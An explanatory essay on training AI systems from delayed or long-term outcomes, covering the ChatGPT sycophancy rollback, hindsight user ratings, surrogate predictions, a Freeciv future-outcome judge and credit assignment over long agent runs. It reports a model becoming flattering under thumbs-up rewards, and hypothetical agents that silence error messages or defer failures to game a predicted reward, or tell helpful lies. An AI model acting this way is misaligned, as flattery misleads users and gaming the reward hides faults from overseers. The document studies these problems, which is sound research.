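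*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account OpenAI published a few days later, says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

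Immediate approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The check before release therefore relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, and was likely to miss the same fault.

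This case fits Liang and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The fault also appeared quickly, and within two days of the full release OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Immediate reactions helped reveal the problem once far more people were using the model. Harm that builds up over months in people's private lives would have been much harder to notice.

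### Asking people again later

OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people again after they have acted on the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone finishes a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts them for a rating. It then monitors their Gmail for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When one arrives, BITE shows them the old conversation and prompts them for a new rating.

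Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them then pointed out that the policy no longer applied.

The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but trust was the only one of the five qualities compared to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If nothing had really changed, at least one of five independent tests would still pass about 23% of the time. So the study shows that people revise their ratings, but it is weak evidence of how much or in which direction. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and two days is too soon to learn how most large decisions turned out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't separate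 better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one could have seen it coming. They did not train a model on these ratings.

Money may be a smaller obstacle than the number of people needed and the time spent waiting for their answers. Participants received between $40 and $100, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings. At that price, 10,000 pairs would cost around $45,000 to $113,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But collecting them would take more people and a longer wait, and late answers may describe a version of the system that the developers have already replaced.

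Dropout is harder to fix with money, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. BITE obtained no second rating for 111 of its 182 conversations. For example, 60 of 100 people might get good advice and 40 bad advice. If half of the first group answer the follow-up but only a quarter of the second do, perhaps because many of the second group have stopped using the service, 30 of the 40 replies will be favourable. The advice will then appear to have worked 75% of the time instead of 60%. Feedback could also underestimate the success rate if angry customers are keener to reply.

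Follow-ups that use data on what a person did next also intrude on privacy. BITE keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and, with permission, shares only the part from between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People who refuse to share their data add to the dropout problem and may be the ones who had the most sensitive conversations.

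### Long-run well-being as a training aim

When people ask a chatbot about a television, a later rating mostly adds a missing fact. They also ask about their relationships, careers and habits, and it is less clear what a good outcome would be there. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term well-being, for users who choose it. They cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it.

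In one of their examples, the harm is delayed and builds up over many replies. Someone repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Each reply that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable, but over several weeks the replies can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. A rater who judged the replies one at a time would find nothing to mark down.

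Anderson and colleagues describe several possible sources of feedback, which differ in cost:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone to live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to show that these qualities predict outcomes that matter.
- Models that forecast a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part would cost more.
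- The most expensive is to follow people over time and compare whole conversations by whether they led to less regret or greater clarity.

They suggest using follow-ups to evaluate models first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

That order makes sense because, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out, diaries and studies that follow the same people for months are hard to run on a large scale. Their results are also hard to trace to a model's behaviour, because many other things affect people's lives in the meantime. Companies can partly solve this by assigning users at random to two versions of a model and comparing the groups later. They would need about 1,600 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in life satisfaction, which is feasible for a service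 with hundreds of millions of users. But this would only compare the two versions overall, and to train a model, developers need to know which of thousands of replies helped.

Companies may also end up measuring the wrong long-run outcome. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Developers of these systems moved from clicks and likes to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. Someone may return every day to a service that is bad for them. A chatbot company that judged well-being by continued subscriptions would make the same mistake over a longer period.

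The user's later opinion shouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately treat neither the first nor the second rating as correct. By the second rating the user has more information, but months of conversation with the AI may also have changed their values. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's view of their own personality can drift towards the traits of the chatbot they use. Hindsight simulation keeps the AI from influencing the facts about the outcome, but the AI can still influence the standards by which a person judges those facts. The consequences may also fall on people who never give a rating, such as the customers waiting for refunds in the billing case.

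Critics of well-being as a goal also worry about paternalism, since somebody at the company would have to decide what is good for users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode themselves, see the model's reasons when it disagrees with them and be free to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. If users have to opt in, those who most want flattery may never switch the mode on.

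Training on outcomes can create a new reason to deceive. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to judge advice by results they specify beforehand, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, instead of by approval. But they point out that overstating a treatment's chances may help a patient stick with it, and exaggerated encouragement may get someone through marathon training. Hindsight feedback discouraged lying in the television example because the lie led to a worse purchase. It would reward a lie that led to better behaviour, since the AI can still raise EU(s, z) by changing what the user does. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on how an AI may pursue good outcomes, so no benefit to the patient can justify a false statement. Developers would have to check for honesty separately, because a patient who recovers after hearing an inflated prognosis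 has little reason to complain about it.

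## Can a late outcome be predicted well enough to serve as feedback now?

A developer can predict whether the quarterly refunds will work and train on that prediction instead of waiting three months for the result, much as central banks use inflation forecasts to set interest rates. A delayed reward model uses what is visible now to estimate a reward that will appear only later. Raters make forecasts too, but the model learns from records of how earlier cases turned out, so it doesn't have to rely on what the AI says about its own work.

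Some of these models correct for outcomes that haven't had time to appear. Others predict the late outcome from early signs, or learn from situations that a computer has replayed to the end.

### Failures that haven't appeared yet

Advertisers want to know how often people who click on an ad go on to buy something, but the purchase can come up to a month after the click. A system that trains on last week's clicks and counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer will underestimate the rate. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model that predicts how long a purchase takes. The system treats a person as a non-buyer if more time has passed than the predicted delay, and leaves the case out if it is too early to tell.

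The same reasoning applies to database migrations. Suppose 20% of them eventually cause a failure, and failures take 90 days on average to appear. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a faulty migration that hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail on any given day. The share of failures that have appeared by day t is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/90).

By day 30, about 28% of the migrations that will eventually fail have visibly failed. Since 20% of all migrations eventually fail, that is about 5.7% of the total. The other 94.3% look clean, but they include the 14.3% that will fail later, so a migration that looks clean on day 30 still has a roughly 15% chance of failing (14.3/94.3).

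| Day | Migrations that have visibly failed | Chance that a clean one will still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 30 | 5.7% | 15% |
| 90 | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 180 | 17.3% | 3.3% |

A clean first month is only weak evidence that a migration succeeded. A rater who gives full marks to every migration that looks clean on day 30 will be wrong about one in seven of them.

To train on such cases, developers can count a migration that is clean on day 30 as 85% of a success and 15% of a failure. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, estimate these fractions, refit both models and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, instead reweight the examples. In the billing case, each failure seen by day 30 would count about 3.5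 times, because about 2.5 more are still to come for each one seen. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that developers using Chapelle's method discard the delay model after training and keep only the model that predicts the eventual outcome. That model can score a new migration on the day it finishes.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed delays. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays are often not exponential and can follow a regular cycle, so they estimate the shape of the delay distribution from the data. For example, if every failure appears only in the quarterly refund run on day 90, a first month without failures is no evidence, and on day 30 the chance of failure is still 20%.

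Early results also can't show whether failures are rare or just slow. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, write the relationship as

rate seen so far = eventual rate × share that has arrived by now.

A visible failure rate of 5.7% on day 30 fits an eventual rate of 20% with an average delay of 90 days and an eventual rate of 10% with an average delay of 36 days equally well. We can tell which is right only by observing the late failures. Li and colleagues therefore use recent clicks to train the model of the eventual rate, and newly arrived purchases, including those from old clicks, to train the model of delays. They also adjust for changes in volume. If a company did twice as many migrations last month as before, a larger share of this week's failures will come from recent work, and delays will look shorter than they are. In a live test in the advertising system of the video app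 Kwai, their method raised purchases and other conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%.

Advertisers mostly use these models to predict what people will do. If developers used one as a reward, the AI could affect the delays as well as the failures. Suppose an agent learns to fill in missing data with default values. The refund program then doesn't crash, and the errors surface much later, in an audit. If the average delay doubles to 180 days, only 3.1% of migrations will have failed by day 30. A model that still assumes the old delays would estimate the eventual failure rate at about 11%, although it is still 20%.

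The method also needs a long record of late failures, each matched to the action that caused it. Advertising systems can match purchases to clicks automatically, but if refunds fail after a database migration, somebody has to investigate why.

### Predicting the late outcome from early signs

In the first month, we can usually observe more than whether the worst has happened. Doctors testing a cancer drug, for example, measure tumour size long before they know how many patients survive. Statisticians call such an early sign a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many early signs into a single prediction of the late outcome.

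The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and shows how an action changes the early signs. The other shows how those signs relate to the late outcome, and may come from people who were not in the experiment. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

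This prediction is right only under three conditions:

- The comparison between those who received the treatment and those who didn't must be fair, as it is when researchers assign people at random.
- The action must affect the late outcome only through the early signs. Once we know the signs and people's backgrounds, knowing whether they received the treatment should tell us nothing more about how they will end up.
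- The early signs must predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The second condition, surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. For example, smaller classes may also improve pupils' confidence or self-control, which test scores only partly capture. Researchers can't check surrogacy from the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues could check such a prediction for a job-training programme in California because nine years of data on the participants already existed. They hid the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's true long-run effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. They suggest building a library of early measures that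 have predicted late outcomes for particular kinds of programme. This makes sense for job training, where a new programme is likely to resemble the old ones, but it may work less well for AI systems, which change faster and are deliberately changed by training.

### How training on the signs breaks the prediction

Suppose half of all past migrations produced error messages in their first month. Of these, 35% later failed, compared with 5% of the rest, so the overall failure rate was 20%. A model that learns from these records will predict a 5% failure rate for any migration that produces no error messages in its first month.

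An agent trained on this prediction can reduce error messages by fixing faults, which may actually make migrations fail less often. But it can also turn the messages off. Every migration would then have a predicted failure rate of 5%, while 20% would still fail. The dropped field at step 8 breaks the condition in another way, because it causes a late failure with no early sign, so the prediction doesn't penalise it.

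Training makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores well. A prediction can be accurate on average for people's past actions and still be badly wrong about the few actions an AI finds by maximising it.

Predictions can also fail when actions affect the late outcome only through the early signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden common causes of the signs and the outcome are enough to make them fail. For example, people with more free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to still use it next year. A change that gets busy people to click more this week doesn't give them more free time, so predictions based on past records will overstate its long-run benefit. Short-run engagement can even rise while the number of people who stay falls.

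### What online platforms have found

Companies that run websites and apps have the most experience predicting late outcomes from early results, because they test thousands of changes a year and most tests last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. They thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision staff would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months. An early measurement of the outcome itself, such as how many people use the site in the first week, often predicted the later result as well as an elaborate combination of measures did.

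But two months may not be long enough to reveal the problem. The exceptions mostly involved quality:

- Facebook stopped using some measures of quality, including one for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.
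- Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. They searched more at first because they had to rephrase their questions, and then came back less often.

A system trained on early activity would have learned the wrong lesson from each of these cases. The cases also resemble choices an AI assistant makes, such as whether to give a useful answer or one that keeps the person typing.

Sigerson and colleagues say that reversals look more common than they are because companies tend to publish these more interesting results. The evidence that reversals are rare is also biased, because teams usually stop tests early when a change has a very large effect. One participant described how a good predictor can stop working once people act on it. Use of a service after 7 days may predict use after 60 days, but it will stop doing so if a team raises 7-day use by sending everyone a notification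 every seventh day. The experts concluded that some long experiments are still needed, at least to check the predictions.

Predicting the late outcome is still better than maximising an early one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) estimated how a policy for targeting customers affected revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates based on early signs were indistinguishable from those based on eventual revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

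Some developers now train on such predictions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that rewards an item for the further browsing a model predicts it will lead to. The predicted browsing stands in for whether the user will come back. This is riskier than using predictions to choose between two finished versions of a product, because the recommender can find items that prolong browsing without making anyone want to return.

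*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving commercial chatbots, describes models that predict whether a user will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. Their scores agreed closely with those of a reward model trained on preferences, but the developers found them unsuitable as direct training rewards. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model also favoured flattery. The developers now use these scores only to help rank candidate replies.

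One possible defence is to predict several behaviours separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this, with predictions over several lengths of time. Developers can then see which behaviour a system is exploiting and count that behaviour against it, though they still have to recognise the exploit.

### Positions that look better and end worse

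If a computer can play a situation forward to the end, developers don't have to infer its value from early signs in old records. Liu, Che and colleagues did this in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (October 2026) with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build cities, research technologies and fight or negotiate with each other. An AI agent played 120 turns against three of the game's built-in computer players. The game shows a running score based on factors such as population, technologies and wonders, but a player who spends early on settlers or research may fall behind on that score at first and win later.

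Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the position with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. To find traps, they saved positions, had the built-in programs play each one to the end eight times, and averaged the final scores. They counted only pairs whose averages clearly differed. They ran similar tests on seven other games.

| Game | Visible score | Pairs that are traps |
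|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | Current score | 26% |
| 2048 | Current score | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | Area | 39% |
| Othello | Number of discs | 68% |

These rates depend on who is playing. The Hearts players moved at random, and deliberately weak programs played several of the other games. In Freeciv, the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Traps also occurred between runs that began from the same saved game, so differences between maps don't explain them.

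The researchers then asked language models which of two Freeciv positions would end better. The higher-scoring position ended better in every pair except the traps. Six models, from a small open one to GPT-6 Astra, were right on only 26–34% of traps but 77–82% of other pairs, which suggests that they mostly followed the score. Warning the larger models that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on traps only to 32–38%.

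Liu and colleagues trained their own judge, a small language model (7 billion parameters), on 10,800 pairs labelled with the results of played-out games. In games it hadn't seen, the judge was right on 77.5% of traps and 88% of other pairs. If 26% of pairs are traps, always picking the higher score would be right 74% of the time, GPT-6 Astra about 69% and the trained judge about 85%.

The judge did more than learn to discount the score, since it still got 69% of traps right using information about gold, technologies, cities and units when the researchers hid all the scores. It got 11% right when it had only the scores.

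Its skill carried over only partly to a different set of rules, where it got 59% of traps right and GPT-6 Astra got 49%, a gap small enough to be chance. Off-the-shelf models did better in some familiar games. GPT-5.6 Sol got 81% of traps right in Othello, though it was right on only 49% of the other pairs.

### Opinions as labels

The result most relevant to human feedback comes from an experiment that varied the labels. The researchers trained two copies of the judge on the same 3,592 pairs, one using the results of played-out games and the other using GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of which position was better. The first copy got 61% of held-out traps right. The second got 39%, which is worse than guessing and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%.

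The opinions came from an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. An expert Freeciv player might well spot many of the traps. But when raters all make the same mistake, as in the billing migration, the label has to come from somewhere else, such as a test run of the refunds.

### From comparisons to a reward for each step

The judge only picks the better of two positions, but training needs a number for each step. Liu and colleagues get one by comparing the current position with a few reference positions whose final scores they already know. They average the judge's estimated chances that the current position will do better than each reference position, and use that average to predict its final score, Φ(s) for a position s.

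Suppose the reference positions ended with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives the current position chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of beating them. The average is 50%, so Φ is the median of the reference scores, 25. If the average rises to 60% after the agent's next decision, Φ rises to 28. The reward for that decision is the difference, +3.

When rewards are built from such differences, an agent that leaves a position and returns to one of equal value earns zero in total, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. In the van game, by contrast, errors in the learned rewards could make driving in circles earn more reward than arriving.

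The credit for a decision at step t also includes what happens afterwards:

credit(t) = Σ λ^(k−t) × [Φ(s_(k+1)) − Φ(s_k)] + λ^(T−t) × [R − Φ(s_T)].

The sum runs over steps k from t to T − 1, where T is the last position, and R is the actual final score. With λ = 0.9, as in the study, a change in predicted score ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a change 50 steps later hardly counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions would cancel, leaving R − Φ(s_t), so the feedback on every decision would again depend on the final score. Choosing λ below 1 makes the feedback more specific to each step but also more dependent on the judge's accuracy.

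For the billing migration, a good judge might lower the predicted chance of success from 90% to 70% when the agent drops the field at step 8. That step would immediately receive −0.2, and the harmless steps around it would receive about zero. A judge that doesn't recognise the danger would also give step 8 about zero.

### How much the agent improved

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with three kinds of reward: the final score alone, the running score, and the judge's predictions. Training started from positions with 20 turns left to play, then 40, 80 and finally all 120. The table shows how much the agent's average final score rose during each phase.

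| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Running score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 |

With 80 turns left, agents trained with the judge gained 8.94 points, 77% more than with the best alternative. Traps are common in that part of the game, and enough has happened for the judge to tell positions apart. But there were only three training runs for each reward, and gains with the judge ranged from 5.4 to 11.6 points. Each agent also continued from its own previous phase, in which agents trained with the judge had gained much less than those trained on the final score, so they may partly have been catching up.

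In the full game, the judge alone did worst. Between turns 10 and 29, its predictions were almost unrelated to how the game ended (a rank correlation of about 0.1), while the running score did somewhat better (about 0.35). The score reflects early growth before the judge can predict whether that growth will last. Liu and colleagues therefore used the running or final score for the first part of each game and switched to the judge around turn 35. Both hybrid rewards produced larger gains than any single reward. Starting with the judge and ending with the final score produced a gain of only 1.76.

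The hybrids had little or no advantage by the end of training. The agent that moved from the final score to the judge finished with an average score of 23.35, compared with 23.29 for the running score and 23.21 for the final score alone. The other hybrid reached 22.37, below both simpler methods. The hybrids had started the last phase from judge-trained agents, so a larger gain in that phase didn't necessarily make them better players. All of these agents outscored the untrained model, which averaged 7.38. The study shows that a judge of future results can help at some stages of training, but not that it produces a better player.

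### What a game allows

Freeciv lets researchers save a position and play it out as often as they like. The game ends after 120 turns, everyone agrees on how to calculate the final score, and losing a simulated city harms nobody. The researchers can also check the judge against real endings and replace its reference positions as the agent improves. In one run, changing only the reference positions turned a slight decline in training scores into a slight improvement.

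Most of the labels for these replays came from games that the built-in programs finished, so they measure only how a position turns out when those programs play it. A position that suits a clever but risky plan may look poor if the programs never try that plan.

Some real work comes close to these conditions. A developer could train a judge on test runs of the refunds, though these wouldn't include the changes that the client's staff and suppliers make later. Developers can't repeatedly test advice about a career or a relationship from the same starting point, so they have to rely on records of other people's lives, where the surrogate index's conditions apply again.

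## How much does a final result reveal about the steps that led to it?

Once the quarterly refunds have failed, the developers of the billing agent no longer need to predict the result, but they have only that one result by which to judge 60 steps. Researchers call feedback on the final result alone "outcome supervision". The developers can't tell from one failure which step caused it, but they can from many results if the agent did different things in different runs.

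Suppose the agent has run 100 similar migrations, and enough time has passed for any failures to appear. It dropped a field that looked unused in 40 of them, and 12 of those (30%) succeeded. It kept the field in the other 60, and 48 of those (80%) succeeded. Dropping fields therefore looks harmful, although nobody rated that step. A hundred runs are plenty to detect a gap this wide, but the developers need many more if later steps narrow it.

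### How the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, a preprint by a single author, compares an AI's chain of reasoning to a factory that tests its products only at the end of the line. Each later stage may repair bad work or spoil good work, and so blurs the difference that an earlier stage made. To measure that difference, let P(x) be the probability that the work is in condition x after a good step, and Q(x) the probability after a bad one. Then

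signal = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x),

summed over all possible conditions. Call the signal right after the step Δ², and let η be the largest share of it that can survive one more step. If step t is part of a run of H steps, then

signal in the final result ≤ η^(H−t) × Δ².

To tell a good step from a bad one, developers need at least roughly 1/signal results.

For example, suppose the work is either in order or faulty, and each step has a 3.9% chance of switching it to the other state, which gives η = 0.85. Suppose also that a good step leaves the work in order 72% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, which makes Δ² about 0.2.

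| Steps still to come | Success after a good step | Success after a bad step | Results needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 54% | 50% | 130 |
| 30 | 52% | 50% | 660 |
| 52 | 50.3% | 50% | 23,000 |

Solving for the number of steps gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, which is how far back n results can reach:

critical horizon ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

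With Δ² = 0.2, 10,000 results can give information about a step up to about 47 steps earlier if η = 0.85, or 72 steps earlier if η = 0.90. Emadi applies this to a semiconductor line with 50 stages, where final tests alone could be enough at η = 0.90 but not at 0.85. The exact formula also depends on how much error the developers accept, but in this example that changes the limit by only about one step.

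Step 8 of the billing migration has 52 steps after it, so at η = 0.85 it is beyond the reach of 10,000 migrations. Using 100,000 migrations would extend the reach by only ln(10)/ln(1/0.85), or about 14 steps, which is just enough to cover the whole run.

Events after the run make it even harder to judge the agent's steps from the final result. If the client's staff and suppliers make 20 changes before the refunds fail, and each change obscures the effect of step 8 as much as one of the agent's steps does, judging step 8 takes about 600,000 results instead of 23,000.

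These figures all depend heavily on η, and Emadi leaves estimating it from data to future work. The effect of the billing fault might fade much less than the table suggests, because no later step restores the field. Suppose that dropping the field always breaks the refunds, and that each of the 52 later steps has a 1% chance of breaking them in some other way. Then 59% of the runs that keep the field at step 8 succeed and none of the runs that drop it do, a difference that a few dozen results would reveal. In this case η is 0.99, and 10,000 results would be enough to detect the effect of a step more than 700 steps before the end.

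Emadi tested the decay formula only on artificial chains with a known η. In one test, with η = 0.7 and 1,000 results for each case, a simple classifier identified the earlier step 89% of the time from one step away. From about 23 steps away it did no better than chance, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly signals fade in real work by AI agents.

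### Why repeated runs from the same start add little

Developers could try to get more information by running each task many times. If those runs tend to succeed or fail together, though, each extra one adds little. When W runs have a correlation of ρ between their results, they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent runs. At ρ = 0.2, 10 runs are worth 3.6, 100 runs are worth 4.8, and no number of runs is worth more than 5. Emadi had a language model make repeated attempts at problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts reduced the noise only as much as 2.2 independent ones would have. Even doubling the effective number of runs extends the critical horizon by only four steps at η = 0.85.

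More random behaviour makes the runs less alike, but it also makes later steps blur the signal more. Emadi therefore expects moderate randomness to work best.

How much the correlation matters depends on what the developers want to know. Some problems are easier than others, which probably explains much of the correlation on GSM8K. Developers therefore learn little about problems in general from sixteen attempts at one easy problem. But if they want the chance of success from one particular position, and the runs from it are random and independent, each run adds independent evidence. They may still need many runs, because the signal fades over later steps. In the two-condition example, work that is certainly in order after step 8 ends well 50.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for work that is certainly faulty. To detect that difference with the usual 80% reliability, developers need about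 18,000 runs from each position.

Running an agent again from the middle of a task is also difficult. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) points out that feeding an agent the same text again doesn't restore the environment it was acting on. To replay the migration from step 8, developers would need a copy of the database as it was at that step, and of anything else the later steps read or change.

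### Where to put the checks

A check partway through the run reduces the number of steps the signal has to pass through. Emadi shows that if every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to judge, because they minimise the longest stretch without a check. With m evenly spaced checks in a run of H steps, that stretch is H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. In a simulated run of 20 steps with three checks, the worst error was 0.41 with even spacing and between 0.69 and 0.77 with the other arrangements Emadi tried.

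A check at step 30 of the billing migration would come only 22 steps after step 8. At η = 0.85, about 180 results could then be enough to judge step 8, instead of 23,000. But the check must be able to detect the fault, so it would have to be something like a trial run of the refunds, because the existing tests would miss it.

Intermediate checks can also lower the total cost of testing. In Emadi's semiconductor example, a final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection costs $50. On the line with η = 0.85, by the formula, judging the earliest stage from final tests alone takes at least 13,700 wafers, or about $137,000 of testing. Adding one inspection in the middle raises the cost per wafer to $60 but reduces the minimum to about 240 wafers, or about $14,000.

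Checks should be closer together where steps blur more. Emadi adds up ln(1/η) over successive steps and places each check as late as possible before the total exceeds what the available data can handle. In an invented customer journey with 50 contacts, where the early contacts blur much more than the later ones, this method places its only check at contact 16 rather than at the midpoint, contact 25.

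The number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the length of the run to keep the number of results needed from growing exponentially. Somebody has to carry out those checks, and whether people can judge single steps well enough is a separate question.

### When final results are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, with good enough data, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for each step, up to factors that grow as a power of the run's length.

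Their method fits a reward model so that the step rewards in each run add up to that run's final score, then trains on those rewards as if someone had supplied them. In the invented scores below, the agent either keeps or drops the field, then runs either all the tests or only a few.

| | All tests | Few tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the field | 9 | 7 |
| Drops the field | 4 | 2 |

If the score is a sum of step rewards, dropping the field must lower it by 5 points and skipping tests must lower it by 2, even though no one scored either step. But if every run had done both or neither, the records would contain only 9s and 2s, and the developers couldn't tell how much of the 7-point difference came from each choice.

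The proof shows why a wrong reward model is limited in how far it can match the totals by overrating early steps and underrating later ones. When many runs pass through the same situation, the data combine the same beginning with different endings, so errors that cancel in one run will show up in another, as they would in the table above.

The data therefore need good coverage. Every situation and action that the trained agent will encounter must also appear reasonably often in the data. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the new agent reaches a situation and takes a certain action there, and how often the agent that produced the data did. If the new agent drops a field in half of its runs and the old one did so in 1%, C is at least 50. With N recorded runs and final scores between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted average score of the new agent is at most proportional to

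H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / N),

where M is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The true reward must be among the candidates.

For a given error, the number of runs needed grows with H³ × C. If a task doubles from 60 steps to 120 and C stays the same, developers need eight times as many runs. By Emadi's formula at η = 0.85, the same doubling would multiply the number of results needed to judge the first step by about 17,000.

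The proof is useful because C concerns coverage of single situations, whereas earlier analyses often relied on coverage of whole trajectories, which can require impossible amounts of data. Suppose the old agent chose at random between two options at each of 60 steps, and its choices didn't affect which situations came next. Any particular choice would appear in half of the runs, so C would be at most 2, but a particular sequence of all 60 choices would appear in only about one run in 10^18.

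Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons between runs, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to people's choices. With comparisons, the data needed can also grow exponentially with the range of possible scores. When one run is far better than the other, raters almost always pick it, so their choices no longer show how much better it is.

### How both results can be true

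Emadi's explanation is that coverage fails in long processes where any step can go wrong. The ratio C then grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Jia and colleagues' guarantee does too.

This is a particular concern for language models. If an agent's situation is the whole text so far, two runs that differ in an early word never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note that in this setting, covering every situation means covering every trajectory. Their guarantee is more useful if different logs can lead to the same situation, for example when two migrations use different commands but leave the database in the same state. The developers then have to decide which differences in the log they can ignore, and they lose the most important information if they ignore the missing field.

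The two papers also measure success differently. Emadi asks whether results can show that a particular step was good, while Jia and colleagues ask whether the trained agent will do well on average. In the first table, a good or bad step 52 steps before the end changes the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. An agent that never learns to get this step right does almost as well on average, so it can satisfy Jia and colleagues' guarantee even though the step is beyond Emadi's horizon.

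But a step can matter even if its effect is small today. If the agent makes many mistakes later in the run, most runs will fail whatever it does at step 8. Once training has made the later steps reliable, the same choice at step 8 may decide whether the refunds work. Small losses from many early steps can also add up.

Jia and colleagues' main result concerns data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own data as they learn. They again find that the data needed grows only as a power of the run's length if a measure of coverage stays small. But they also construct a two-step task where learning from results is exponentially harder. The data needed for this task grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, rather than with the number of steps. So even a short run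 can be hard to learn from if its steps contribute to the result in a complicated enough way.

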